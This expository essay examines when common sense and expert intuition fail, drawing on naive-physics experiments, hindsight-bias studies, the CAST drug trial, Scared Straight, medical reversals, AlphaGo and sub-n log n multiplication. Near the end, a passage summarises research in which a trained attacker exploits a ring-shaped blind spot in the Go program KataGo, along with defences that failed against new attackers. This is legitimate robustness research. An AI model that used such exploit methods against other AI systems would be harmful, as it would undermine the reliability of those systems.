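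Galileo noticed that differences in falling speed shrink in thinner substances. He wrote that a marble egg sinks through water a hundred times as fast as a hen's egg, but in air gets less than four finger-breadths ahead in a fall of 20 cubits. This suggests that they would fall at the same speed in a vacuum. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, which has no air to slow them, and they landed together. The old belief that heavier things fall faster was a fair description of falling through air or water, which was the only kind of falling anyone had seen.

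### Balls that leave curved tubes

Schools now teach Newton's laws, but psychologists have found that many students still expect objects to move in ways those laws rule out. In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked them to draw where each ball would go once nothing was forcing it to curve. The right answer was always a straight line. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reports that 15 of the students had no formal physics education, 22 had taken one high school course and 10 had taken at least one college course.

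| Problem | Students who drew a curved path |
|---|---|
| Ball leaves a C-shaped tube | 33% |
| Ball leaves a spiral tube | 51% |
| Ball whirling on a string comes loose | 30% |

The sample was small, so the 51% could easily have been 40% or 60% with other students. But later studies found similar results. On average, about 36% of answers were curves, rising to 49% among people with no formal physics education.

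In interviews, some students explained that the tube gave the ball a curving "momentum" that would gradually wear off. This closely resembles the impetus theory of medieval scholars such as Jean Buridan. They believed that a thrower gives a ball an inner force, or impetus, that keeps the ball moving until the impetus fades. In Newton's physics, a ball needs a force to change its speed or direction, but not to keep moving. The impetus theory comes naturally to people because the balls they roll do slow down and stop, though the cause is friction.

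McCloskey then asked students what happens when a walking person drops a ball. In "Intuitive Physics" (1983), he reported that 45% knew it would travel forward as it fell, about half thought it would fall straight down, and a few thought it would go backward. Those who answered "straight down" made the same assumption that Galileo had exposed in the tower argument 350 years earlier.

They also acted on this belief. When McCloskey had students walk across a room and drop a golf ball onto a target, 73% of those who had taken physics correctly let go before they reached the target, compared with 13% of those who hadn't. The three psychologists had warned that courses might teach students only a "new terminology" for their old errors. This result is more encouraging, although students who choose physics may differ from the others in other ways.

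Some children correct the mistake without taking a course. *Development of naive beliefs about moving objects* (Krist, 2000) found that many give up the straight-down belief between the ages of 8 and 12. Those who still held it also released the ball later. Younger children apply the belief more widely. *The development of beliefs about falling objects* (Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey, 1985) found that preschoolers generally expect even a ball that rolls off a table to drop straight down.

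Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, tested children aged 4 to 12 and college students on the curved tube problem. The youngest children did as well as the college students, and school-aged children did worse than either. Many people therefore seem to pick up the error as they grow up, rather than starting with it and keeping it until a teacher corrects it.

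### Seeing and drawing

A wrong drawing doesn't prove that a person would be fooled by the real event. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, showed people several possible paths for a ball leaving McCloskey's curved tube. Adults picked the right path more often when they saw the ball moving than when they saw still pictures. Kim and Spelke (1992), in *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, cite similar evidence about dropped objects. An object released from a moving carrier looks natural to adults only if it falls in a forward parabola, though many adults say that it would fall straight down.

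Seeing the motion doesn't always help. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of their participants believed a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the thrower's hand. People made the same mistake when they watched animations of shallow throws. This is also a problem for the impetus account, because a ball whose impetus is fading should slow down. Hecht and Bertamini suggest that people project their own intentions onto the ball.

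Kim (1999) describes two interpretations of such errors. McCloskey thought that students reason from a general theory much like the medieval one, while others think they assemble an answer from separate pieces of knowledge. The second view better explains why answers change with the question. Many people who draw a curved path for a ball leaving a tube correctly say that water leaves a coiled garden hose in a straight line. McCloskey's own figures also support the second view. Since 51% of students drew a curve for the spiral tube and 33% for the C-shaped one, at least 18% must have treated the two tubes differently. He could reply that a longer spiral puts more impetus into the ball, but that would make his theory harder to test.

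In *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, Cooke and Breedin (1994) take the rival view that people make up theories of motion as they need them. Other experimenters chose problems on which people's answers contradict the impetus theory, and concluded that people sometimes use the theory afterwards to justify an answer they reached from past experience. That account seems more likely, though people's mistakes are too regular to be guesses.

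According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have more recently proposed that people roughly simulate a scene in their heads, much as a computer game does. If people use simulation for some tasks and explicit reasoning for others, they could be good at one kind of task and bad at the other. Smith, Battaglia and Vul argue for such a division in *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*. They point out that people who can stack dishes in an elaborate pile on a drying rack have trouble explaining how gravity works in basic situations. A questionnaire about falling objects measures what people say about motion, so it may greatly underestimate how well they deal with it in practice.

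### Catching the ball

People can even succeed at a task without knowing a fact that the task seems to require. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed skilled fielders running to catch balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran so that the tangent of the angle at which they looked up at the ball, $\tan\alpha$, rose at a constant rate, rather than working out where the ball would land and running there.

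To see why this works, ignore the air and imagine a fielder already standing where the ball will come down. If the ball's horizontal speed is $u$ and its flight lasts for a time $T$, then at time $t$ its height above the fielder's eyes is $\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)$ and its horizontal distance is $u(T-t)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{g\,t}{2u}$$

which rises steadily. If the ball is going to fall short, the rise slows down, and the fielder should run forward. If it is going overhead, the rise speeds up, and the fielder should run back. A fielder who keeps the rise steady will meet the ball, but the rule never tells him where or when it will land. He might give a poor answer if asked, and his catches would be no evidence that the answer was right.

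Common sense about motion is also reliable within the conditions people usually meet and fails outside them, where people feel just as certain of it. A builder can safely treat the Earth as motionless, but a gunner whose shell stays in the air for a minute can't, because the Earth's rotation may make the shell miss by tens of metres. The belief that heavier objects fall faster correctly predicts which of two same-sized balls will land first in air, but not on the Moon.

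Even the curved path out of the spiral is correct for some things. A thesis by Dye cites evidence that people leaving a spiral maze on foot keep curving, and proposes that students wrongly extend this to balls. Physics teachers tend to make the opposite mistake and expect a person to go straight, as a ball would.

Practical success supports a belief only if things would have gone worse had the belief been false. A fielder who misjudges a ball drops it, so his catches are good evidence that his way of running works. But people who believed that the Earth stood still never faced such a test, because their houses were as steady on the moving Earth as they would have been on a still one.

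## Treatments and social facts that seemed obvious until tested

The belief that the Earth doesn't move is famous because it was wrong. People rarely talk about obvious beliefs that turned out to be right, so a list of famous mistakes can't show how often common sense is wrong. Measuring that requires testing many plausible beliefs and counting the failures. Social scientists and doctors have come closest to doing this, because they often test things that people in their field already believe.

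### Lazarsfeld's soldiers

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a study based on surveys of more than half a million American soldiers during the Second World War. He began with a list of results, including three that appear in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer* (Grogan-Kaylor): better-educated men had more psychoneurotic symptoms than less educated men, men from the country were usually in better spirits than men from cities, and Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands. Lazarsfeld asked why anyone would spend so much money to establish such obvious facts.

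He then revealed that the researchers had found the opposite of every statement. The less educated men had more symptoms, and the city men adjusted better to army life. Readers who had believed that farm boys adjusted better because they were used to hard work and rough living could have explained the true finding just as easily, since city men are used to crowds and to taking orders from a boss. Scientific American's *The Anti-Predictor* recounts that Duncan Watts, who later worked on the survey of 4,407 claims, opens a book with this story.

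Lazarsfeld exaggerated a little when he described the real findings as the opposite of his statements. The study found only that Southerners were no better than Northerners at adjusting to the tropics. He also picked a handful of results from two thick volumes. One reader of the essay *Hindsight devalues science* suggested that most results in social science may be predictable and that somebody had cherry-picked the exceptions. Lazarsfeld's readers also thought they were looking at the results of an enormous study, so they may have been trusting the researchers as much as their own common sense.

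A fairer test would show one group a finding and another group its reverse. Education Week's *Column One* (1991) reports that the educational psychologist N. L. Gage knew of two studies in which people called contradictory findings obvious. Gage's own example was the belief that pupils learn more when they spend more time on a subject. Around 1900, Joseph Mayer Rice had found that extra time on spelling did not make children better spellers.

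If people are equally likely to call a finding and its reverse obvious, their sense of obviousness is no evidence for either. This conclusion is much stronger than Lazarsfeld's list supports, but it applies only to statements that also sound reasonable when reversed, which excludes statements like "soldiers dislike being shot at".

### Knowing how it turned out

Findings also seem more obvious once people have heard them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, now called hindsight bias, in a 1975 paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He had students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains, while the British commanders were used to fighting on plains. The students, in five groups of 20, then estimated the probability of four outcomes.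 One group wasn't told what had happened. Each of the other groups read an extra sentence giving one of the outcomes as the true one.

| Outcome | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

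The British did win, but the effect was much the same for outcomes that never happened. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta. The estimate rose in all 24 of his comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The British victory, with a rise of 23.4 points, is an extreme case.

Students also reinterpreted the facts to fit the result. In another run of the experiment, they rated on a seven-point scale how much each fact had mattered. Those told that the British had won gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

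Raising an estimate after hearing the outcome can be rational. A student might learn from a British victory that large colonial armies usually won such wars. The mistake is to think that one would have given the higher estimate anyway. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a later experiment, people forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked months later to recall their forecasts, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

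FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 study and two failures. The successful attempt had 890 participants, but the researchers behind a failed attempt from 2025 doubt that Fischhoff's original result is reliable. Many other experiments have found the bias, though its average size is modest. Psychologists have also found it in people's judgements of scientific results, where it shrinks when people have to think about how the research could have turned out differently.

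### An explanation for either result

Watts goes further and argues that common sense can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. People predict and explain what others do by imagining themselves in the same position. In *Common sense and sociological explanations* (Watts, 2014), he gives the example of American teachers who secretly corrected their pupils' answers on standardised tests. An economist can explain the cheating by imagining himself in a teacher's place and thinking of her low pay, her frustrations and the small chance of getting caught. If the data had shown almost no cheating, he could have explained that in the same way, by thinking of her concern for the children and her fear of losing her job.

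Watts thinks an explanation like this can seem to identify a cause just because it makes the behaviour understandable. It can miss the real cause, partly because people leave out details that matter when they imagine a situation. In one experiment, shoppers bought more German wine when the shop played German music. Someone imagining how they would choose a bottle would probably not think of the music.

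Common sense works much better in everyday life because people discover their mistakes quickly. Watts borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Gordon, in which a waiter in an unfamiliar restaurant addresses Gordon in a Slavic language. Gordon can imagine that the waiter has mistaken him for a fellow countryman or is a spy looking for his contact. He replies in English, and the waiter admits that he took Gordon for someone else. Someone who designs a policy for thousands of strangers rarely gets such a clear answer.

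Watts therefore wants sociologists to test an explanation by using it to predict a case they didn't build it from. Many people explained the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 and drew lessons about how companies should be run. When critics asked them to show that their explanations held for other companies, they answered that they were talking only about Enron. But their lessons were useful only if the explanations also applied to other companies.

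Turco and Zuckerman (2017), in *Verstehen for Sociology*, accept that sociologists often make behaviour understandable without testing what caused it. Watts replies that he and his critics disagree less than they think, and that much of their objection comes from misreading his claim that understandable explanations and scientifically valid ones are in tension. An explanation that makes sense is no less likely to be true, but people may stop looking further once they have one.

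### The heart drugs

Doctors in the 1980s knew that people who survive a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. They presumed that a disturbance of the heart's rhythm caused these deaths. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent some of the deaths. *Surrogate Outcome Measures in Critical Care*, which sets out this reasoning, remarks that "no hypothesis made more sense".

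It is easier to see now that extra beats might be a sign of a badly damaged heart without being what kills the patient, in which case suppressing them would leave the underlying damage untreated. The beats were a proxy for the risk of death, and nobody had shown that reducing them would reduce that risk. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, some drugs that act on heart rhythm, such as beta blockers, were known to save lives, but it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing extra beats. A pilot study that began in 1982 tested whether four drugs could safely suppress the beats in 500 patients. The full trial, CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987.

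The trial enrolled patients who had recently had a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors tried up to three drugs on each patient. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had a drug that suppressed their extra beats. Doctors then randomly assigned each of these patients to take either that drug or a placebo. So by the measure doctors used in their clinics, treatment had already worked for everyone in the comparison.

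After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5; *Preliminary report*, 1989). The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (Lauer, 2018) says that cardiologists remember where they were when they heard the news, as other people do with President Kennedy's assassination.

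*Final Report CAST Study* (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991) reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or one extra death for about every 21 people treated. Most of the excess was in deaths from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, with 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

A doctor could hardly have discovered this from experience. Of 40 such patients on the drugs, about three would die in ten months on average, compared with one or two without them. Three deaths would not have surprised her, because these patients had damaged hearts. Fainting and other non-fatal problems were no more common on the drugs than on placebo, so they would not have alerted her. Each patient's heart recordings also looked better than before.

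The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial longer. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it. Even when the investigators published the final analysis, they did not know how encainide and flecainide had killed people. Expecting trouble from drugs that interfere with the electrical signals in a damaged heart seems natural now, but it would seem much less so if the patients had lived.

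Doctors may since have drawn too broad a lesson from CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that the warning against flecainide for people who have had a heart attack was justified, but that doctors then applied it to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial never tested. If that is right, they were again relying on a plausible assumption.

### Scared Straight

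In the 1970s, prisoners serving long sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began holding sessions for teenagers who had been in trouble or seemed likely to be. The prisoners shouted at the teenagers and described the violence of prison life. The idea was that teenagers commit crimes because punishment seems remote, so seeing it up close should deter them. *Scared Straight!*, a 1978 documentary about the programme, reported that 16 of the 17 teenagers it followed had stayed out of trouble for three months. The film won an Academy Award, and other states set up similar programmes.

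The film had no comparison group. Many teenagers who have been in trouble go three months without being caught again, whether or not they make such a visit. To find out what the visits did, researchers needed to assign some teenagers to go and others not to.

The 2013 version of a systematic review by Anthony Petrosino and colleagues includes nine trials of this kind, all American, with 946 young people, nearly all of them boys. In the seven trials whose reoffending results the reviewers could combine, the odds of offending again were 1.68 times as high for teenagers who had visited a prison as for those who had not (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30% of the teenagers who had not visited a prison offended again, this would mean that about 42% of those who had visited did.

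The trials were small, the newest dates from 1992, and some had serious faults. In James Finckenauer's study of the Rahway programme, 41% of the visitors and 11% of the comparison group committed new offences within six months, but the random assignment had partly broken down. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain. Still, the trials do not support the claim that the visits prevent crime, and the combined result makes it likely that the visits increase it.

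One of the nine trials was more than ten years old when the film came out. In 1967, Michigan's Department of Corrections sent a group of boys on a prison tour and found that 43% of them offended again, compared with 17% of those who didn't go. The department never published the study in a journal. The first version of Petrosino's review appeared in 2002, but a television series called *Beyond Scared Straight* ran from 2011 to 2015.

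People now offer several explanations for the harm. The boys may have admired the prisoners, taken the visit as a dare, or made friends with other boys who broke the law. Each explanation makes sense, as the original idea did, but the trials weren't designed to distinguish between them.

### Counting the reversals

CAST and Scared Straight are also famous failures, so we can't estimate a rate from them either. Vinay Prasad and colleagues came closer to one in 2013 by reviewing the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. They found 1,344 original articles that tested a medical practice. Most tested a new one, but 363 tested a practice that doctors already used.

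| Result for the established practice | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found to be no better than a simpler or older alternative, or worse | 146 | 40.2% |
| Upheld | 138 | 38.0% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 21.8% |

Leaving out the inconclusive articles from the total of 363, the practice failed in 51% of cases. One of the failures was vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a broken vertebra to steady it and relieve the pain. In two trials published in 2009, patients who had a sham procedure did about as well as those who had the real one. A reversed treatment is often useless rather than deadly, but a useless operation still has risks and costs money.

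In 2019, Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues did a later count that covered more journals. They found 396 reversals in more than 3,000 randomised trials from three leading medical journals, or about 13%. Because that total includes trials of new treatments, the comparable figure from 2013 is 146 out of 1,344, or 11%, so the later count doesn't show that medicine had improved.

The 40% figure doesn't mean that 40% of what doctors do is useless. Large trials are expensive, so researchers tend to run them when they have some reason to doubt a practice. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 of them don't work. If researchers test 40 of the bad ones and 40 of the good ones, half the tests will find that the practice doesn't work, although only a tenth of all practices are bad. Journals may also prefer to publish surprising results. And nobody runs a trial to find out whether surgeons should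 stop a severed artery from bleeding, so the figure leaves out some of the practices most certain to work.

The true rate could also be higher than 40%, because doctors may never think to test some of their worst habits. The BMJ's *Clinical Evidence* project, which started from treatments instead of articles, rated about 35% of some 3,000 treatments as beneficial or likely to be, and about 15% as doubtful, harmful or a trade-off between benefit and harm. The more worrying figure may be the other half, for which there wasn't enough evidence to judge.

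Prasad's count does show that a practice can seem sensible to most of a well-trained profession, become routine, and still have roughly an even chance of failing when someone doubts it enough to run a trial.

### From past errors to present ones

A sceptic can use this record to argue against common sense as a whole:

1. Many beliefs that people once found obvious turned out to be false.
2. People today have no better way of telling which of their obvious beliefs are true.
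3. So many beliefs that people now find obvious are probably false.

Larry Laudan made a well-known argument of this type about scientific theories in 1981. The version about common sense has a weakness because "many" can mean a large number or a large share. Suppose someone has 10,000 beliefs that they consider obvious, and 1% are wrong. They then have 100 false beliefs and don't know which ones, so the sceptic's conclusion is true. But a belief picked at random still has a 99% chance of being right, which is all most people want from common sense.

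We can't tell from the historical record whether the share is nearer 1% or 40%, because the people who compile it look for errors. A writer in Chronicles, an opinion magazine, makes this complaint about the quizzes that sociology teachers use to show students how little they know. The writer argues that nearly every answer gives the student no reason to change their mind, so the quizzes show that common sense is basically correct. The article gives no count, so this is only an opinion. But quiz writers have good reason to look for questions that students get wrong, and if they struggle to find them, that is some evidence for common sense.

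Memory is also selective in the other direction. People remember dramatic mistakes made by others, but hindsight bias makes them forget their own surprises. A doctor who prescribed flecainide in 1988 may sincerely recall having had doubts. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who underestimate how much they have had to learn may see no surprises in their past and then meet many in the future. The list of past errors is therefore a biased sample, but we can't assume it is too long, because the biases pull in opposite directions.

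The second premise is also partly out of date. People in 1500 had no randomised trials, so they couldn't have discovered that a popular treatment raised the death rate from 3.5% to 8.3%. Beliefs that have since passed such tests deserve more confidence than beliefs nobody has checked. For unchecked beliefs, the induction works best within a narrow class. Many treatments that made sense failed in trials, so there is good reason to run a trial of another one. The fact that many obvious beliefs of all kinds were false is only a weak reason to doubt that you own a coat.

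Philosophers who defend common sense can reply that none of these failures discredits the beliefs they care about. Experts saw value in suppressing extra heartbeats, and the public saw value in prison visits, but neither belief belongs with Moore's truisms, such as that he had a body. The investigators relied on beliefs like Moore's to discover the errors. They doubted that the drugs saved lives, but they took it for granted that patients are separate people, that the dead stay dead, and that a name on a list still refers to the same man ten months later. Rejecting all such beliefs would remove the evidence for the argument from past errors, just as it would for Russell's argument from physics.

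This is a strong reply, but a defender can easily make it empty. If, whenever a belief fails a test, they say it was never really common sense, then common sense is true by definition and its perfect record means nothing. To avoid this, they have to say which beliefs they are defending before the results come in, much as Watts asks sociologists to predict new cases. Moore published his list in 1925 and it has held up for a century, but it is a short list of very safe beliefs.

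A defender could instead pick out the reliable beliefs by how people came to hold them, without mentioning whether they are true. For example, common sense might be trustworthy when mistakes have quick and visible consequences for the people who make them. This rule could turn out to be false, and someone could check it by using it to sort a few hundred untested beliefs and then testing them all. Unlike Moore's list, it includes a good deal of practical knowledge. A doctor who resets a dislocated shoulder can see at once whether the arm moves properly. But a doctor who prescribed flecainide saw fewer extra heartbeats on a chart and could not see which of her patients would have lived without it.

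## Expert intuition overturned in Go and in algorithms

Professional Go players get clearer feedback than doctors who prescribed flecainide did. A game ends within hours with a clear winner, and the opponent tries to punish every mistake. If quick, visible consequences make judgement trustworthy, theirs should be excellent. It was very good, but in 2016 a computer program's play began to reveal errors in it.

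In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones removes it. A game often lasts more than 200 moves, so the loser doesn't know which move caused the loss. For centuries, players judged moves by principles that teachers passed on to pupils.

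### Move 37

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth line.

Players then had good reason to doubt AlphaGo's move on the fifth line. In the opening, a stone on the third line helps secure territory along the edge, and a stone on the fourth helps build influence towards the centre. Pressing down from the fifth line invites the opponent to take territory along the fourth, which most teachers thought gave away too much. One commentator took the move for a mistake. It also surprised Lee, according to *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. He thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and went on to lose the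 game.

According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. The estimate came from a part of the program trained on records of human games to predict the next move. AlphaGo used these predictions to decide which moves to examine first. It then read ahead and estimated each move's chance of winning, and move 37 came out best even though a human was unlikely to play it.

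The estimate measures how surprising a move is, not how good it is. In the fourth game Lee played a move that DeepMind also put at about 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Most moves with odds like that are presumably blunders. Winning the second game doesn't prove that move 37 was good either, since people often win despite a bad move. AlphaGo's record is better evidence of its judgement. It beat Lee four games to one, and in 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, three games to none.

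Ke was too harsh when he said afterwards that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go, a remark quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Researchers found that about 40% of professionals' moves since 1950 matched the first choice of a much stronger program, on a board with 361 points. Professional judgement was usually sensible and sometimes wrong, but nobody could tell which judgements were wrong until there was a stronger player to compare them with.

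### What the professionals changed

AlphaGo overturned the rule against invading a corner early. A player often opens with a stone near a corner, where the fourth lines in from the two edges cross. The opponent can invade underneath it, where the third lines cross, and usually keeps the corner, but the defender gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Teachers used to say that early in the game the wall was worth more than the corner. AlphaGo's later versions invaded early and skipped some of the usual follow-up moves, which would have strengthened the wall. Professionals copied them, and within a couple of years the early invasion was routine.

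Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how far such changes went. They studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, they used KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The smaller the drop in that chance, the higher the move's quality score. Quality hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

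The study measured novelty by finding the move at which each game departed from every earlier game in the records. If an earlier game had the same first nine moves but none had the same first ten, the tenth move was the novel one. Departures should come later as the records grow, and they did until 2016, when they suddenly began to come earlier.

Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which left novel moves only about 0.09 points behind. Tradition had therefore been a fair guide, since departing from it had led to worse moves on average. Players became better at choosing when to depart from tradition, rather than discovering that novelty is good in itself.

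Shin and colleagues give good evidence that memorising the machine's moves doesn't fully explain the players' improvement. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before.

Timing alone can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes two further findings that make this likely. In one study, play stayed at about the same level after AlphaGo's victory and improved only when a free program came out in early 2017, so professionals seem to have gained more from consulting a program than from watching one win. In the other, players with access to the program improved significantly, while Korean players who were in the army and had no access did not, though soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

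*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) seems to disagree, finding that AI caused only a modest and short-lived change in the opening, based on 118,348 games going back to 1600. But its measures use the first two moves, and the corner invasion normally comes later, so both findings can be right.

Beheim also gives an example of how players had settled such questions before. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate. The move soon vanished from professional play. He may have been right, because a win rate depends on who plays the move as well as on the move itself. But once professionals stopped playing it, there were no new games between them to test his criticism.

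### Groups that amateurs read correctly

KataGo, which Shin and colleagues used to evaluate moves, had a blind spot of its own. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to look for its weaknesses. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, though human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

The attacker won by making a small, secure group of stones and letting KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones formed a ring. It then surrounded the ring from outside. A decent amateur would see that the ring was in danger and save it, but KataGo treated it as safe until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

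KataGo had become strong mainly by playing against itself. Neither side in those games had learned to set the trap, so its mistake about rings almost never lost it a game. Millions of games had tested its judgement only in the positions that players like it tended to reach. This hardly affects Shin and colleagues' results, since such rings are rare in professional games, but it shows that a program with a superhuman record can still make an error that a club player would notice.

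In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Wang, Pelrine and Gleave, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each defence, usually with another version of the ring.

### The fastest way to multiply

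Computer scientists can test a belief with a proof, which is stricter than a won game because it covers every case, including ones nobody has thought of. For about fifty years, they firmly believed something about multiplication that they had not proved.

Children learn at school to multiply two numbers by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. For two numbers of $n$ digits, that takes $n^2$ small multiplications, or a trillion if each number has a million digits. In *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, Murtagh (2026) writes that mathematicians thought for millennia that this was the fastest method, until a 23-year-old student proved them wrong in 1960.

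The student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a way to save one multiplication in four. Multiplying 12 by 34 his way takes three multiplications: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, which is the number of tens, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Applying the method repeatedly to the halves of long numbers cuts the trillion multiplications to about 3 billion.

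Later methods total each column before carrying. In 1234 × 5678, the products of the digits add up to 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32 in the seven columns, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) finds the column totals quickly. The computer uses it to convert each number's digits into a new list, then multiplies the two lists position by position. A reverse transform of the result gives the totals.

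In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used this idea to get close to $n \log n$ steps and predicted that someone would reach it. $\log n$ is roughly the number of times you have to halve $n$ to get to 1. For a million that is about 20, so $n \log n$ is about 20 million. The formula describes how the work grows and ignores constant factors, so the real number of steps may be many times larger. Harvey and van der Hoeven eventually confirmed the prediction in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* noted that no one had yet proved that a quicker method is impossible.

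Most specialists thought that no method took fewer than about $n \log n$ steps. Every improvement since 1971 had moved closer to that number without passing it. The FFT, which also takes about $n \log n$ steps, had not been beaten since 1965. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the existing proofs that nothing could beat the FFT all covered only restricted kinds of calculation. One from 1973, for example, applied only to algorithms that never multiply by a constant larger than 1.

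The remaining evidence was mainly that clever people had looked for something faster and failed. How much their failure should count depends on how likely they were to find a faster method if one existed. Suppose a specialist initially thought a faster method was as likely to exist as not. If researchers had a 90% chance of finding an existing method within fifty years, their failure should have lowered the probability that one existed to about 9%. If they had only a 10% chance, it should have fallen only to about 47%.

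### Below n log n

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written proofs that multiplication and the Fourier transform need fewer than $n \log n$ steps. The new bounds are of the form $n(\log n)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ a little below 1. Other people quickly improved on these bounds, as recorded on Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records. The last column gives each formula's reduction when $n$ is a million, ignoring constant factors.

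| Problem | Date in 2026 | Power of the logarithm, α | Reduction at n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 6 October (OpenAI) | 1 − 2⁻¹⁸² | Less than 1 part in 10⁵⁴ |
| Multiplication | 11 October (others) | About 0.9985 | 0.5% |
| Fourier transform | 6 October (OpenAI) | 1 − 10⁻¹³ | 3 parts in 10¹³ |
| Fourier transform | 11 October (others) | About 0.9990 | 0.3% |
| Fourier transform | 24 November (OpenAI) | ½, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers | About 78% |

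David Harvey, who helped find the $n \log n$ method, was astonished by the multiplication result. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that most of the other surprising results in the release "were at least supposed to be true". He thinks people who joked about the size of the saving missed the point. Half a century of work since Schönhage and Strassen had removed a factor of $\log \log n$. Even a tiny fixed power of $\log n$ eventually grows larger than that, though only for numbers far too long to write down.

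The new multiplication method still transforms, multiplies and transforms back. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains that the method arranges the digits in a many-dimensional grid, so that one large transform becomes many small ones. It then does the small transforms together in enormous batches, which takes very slightly less work than doing them one at a time. Vitalik calls most of the recent algorithms "galactic" because their constant factors are too large for the algorithms to be useful at any practical size.

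Harvey, one of the few people who fully understand the previous record, had understood only a small part of the multiplication paper after two weeks of very hard work. If the new method is that difficult for Harvey, researchers were probably unlikely to find it by themselves, and their long failure to do so was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The November result on the Fourier transform is much stronger. It applies to a standard model in which each step adds two earlier values after multiplying them by any constants. OpenAI proved that about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ steps are enough for $N$ samples, and that no method in this model can use fewer, apart from very small factors. For a million samples, $\log N$ is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so Maier puts the largest possible saving at a factor of four or five. Even that estimate leaves out the time needed to move data in memory, so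 scanners and phones will go on using the FFT.

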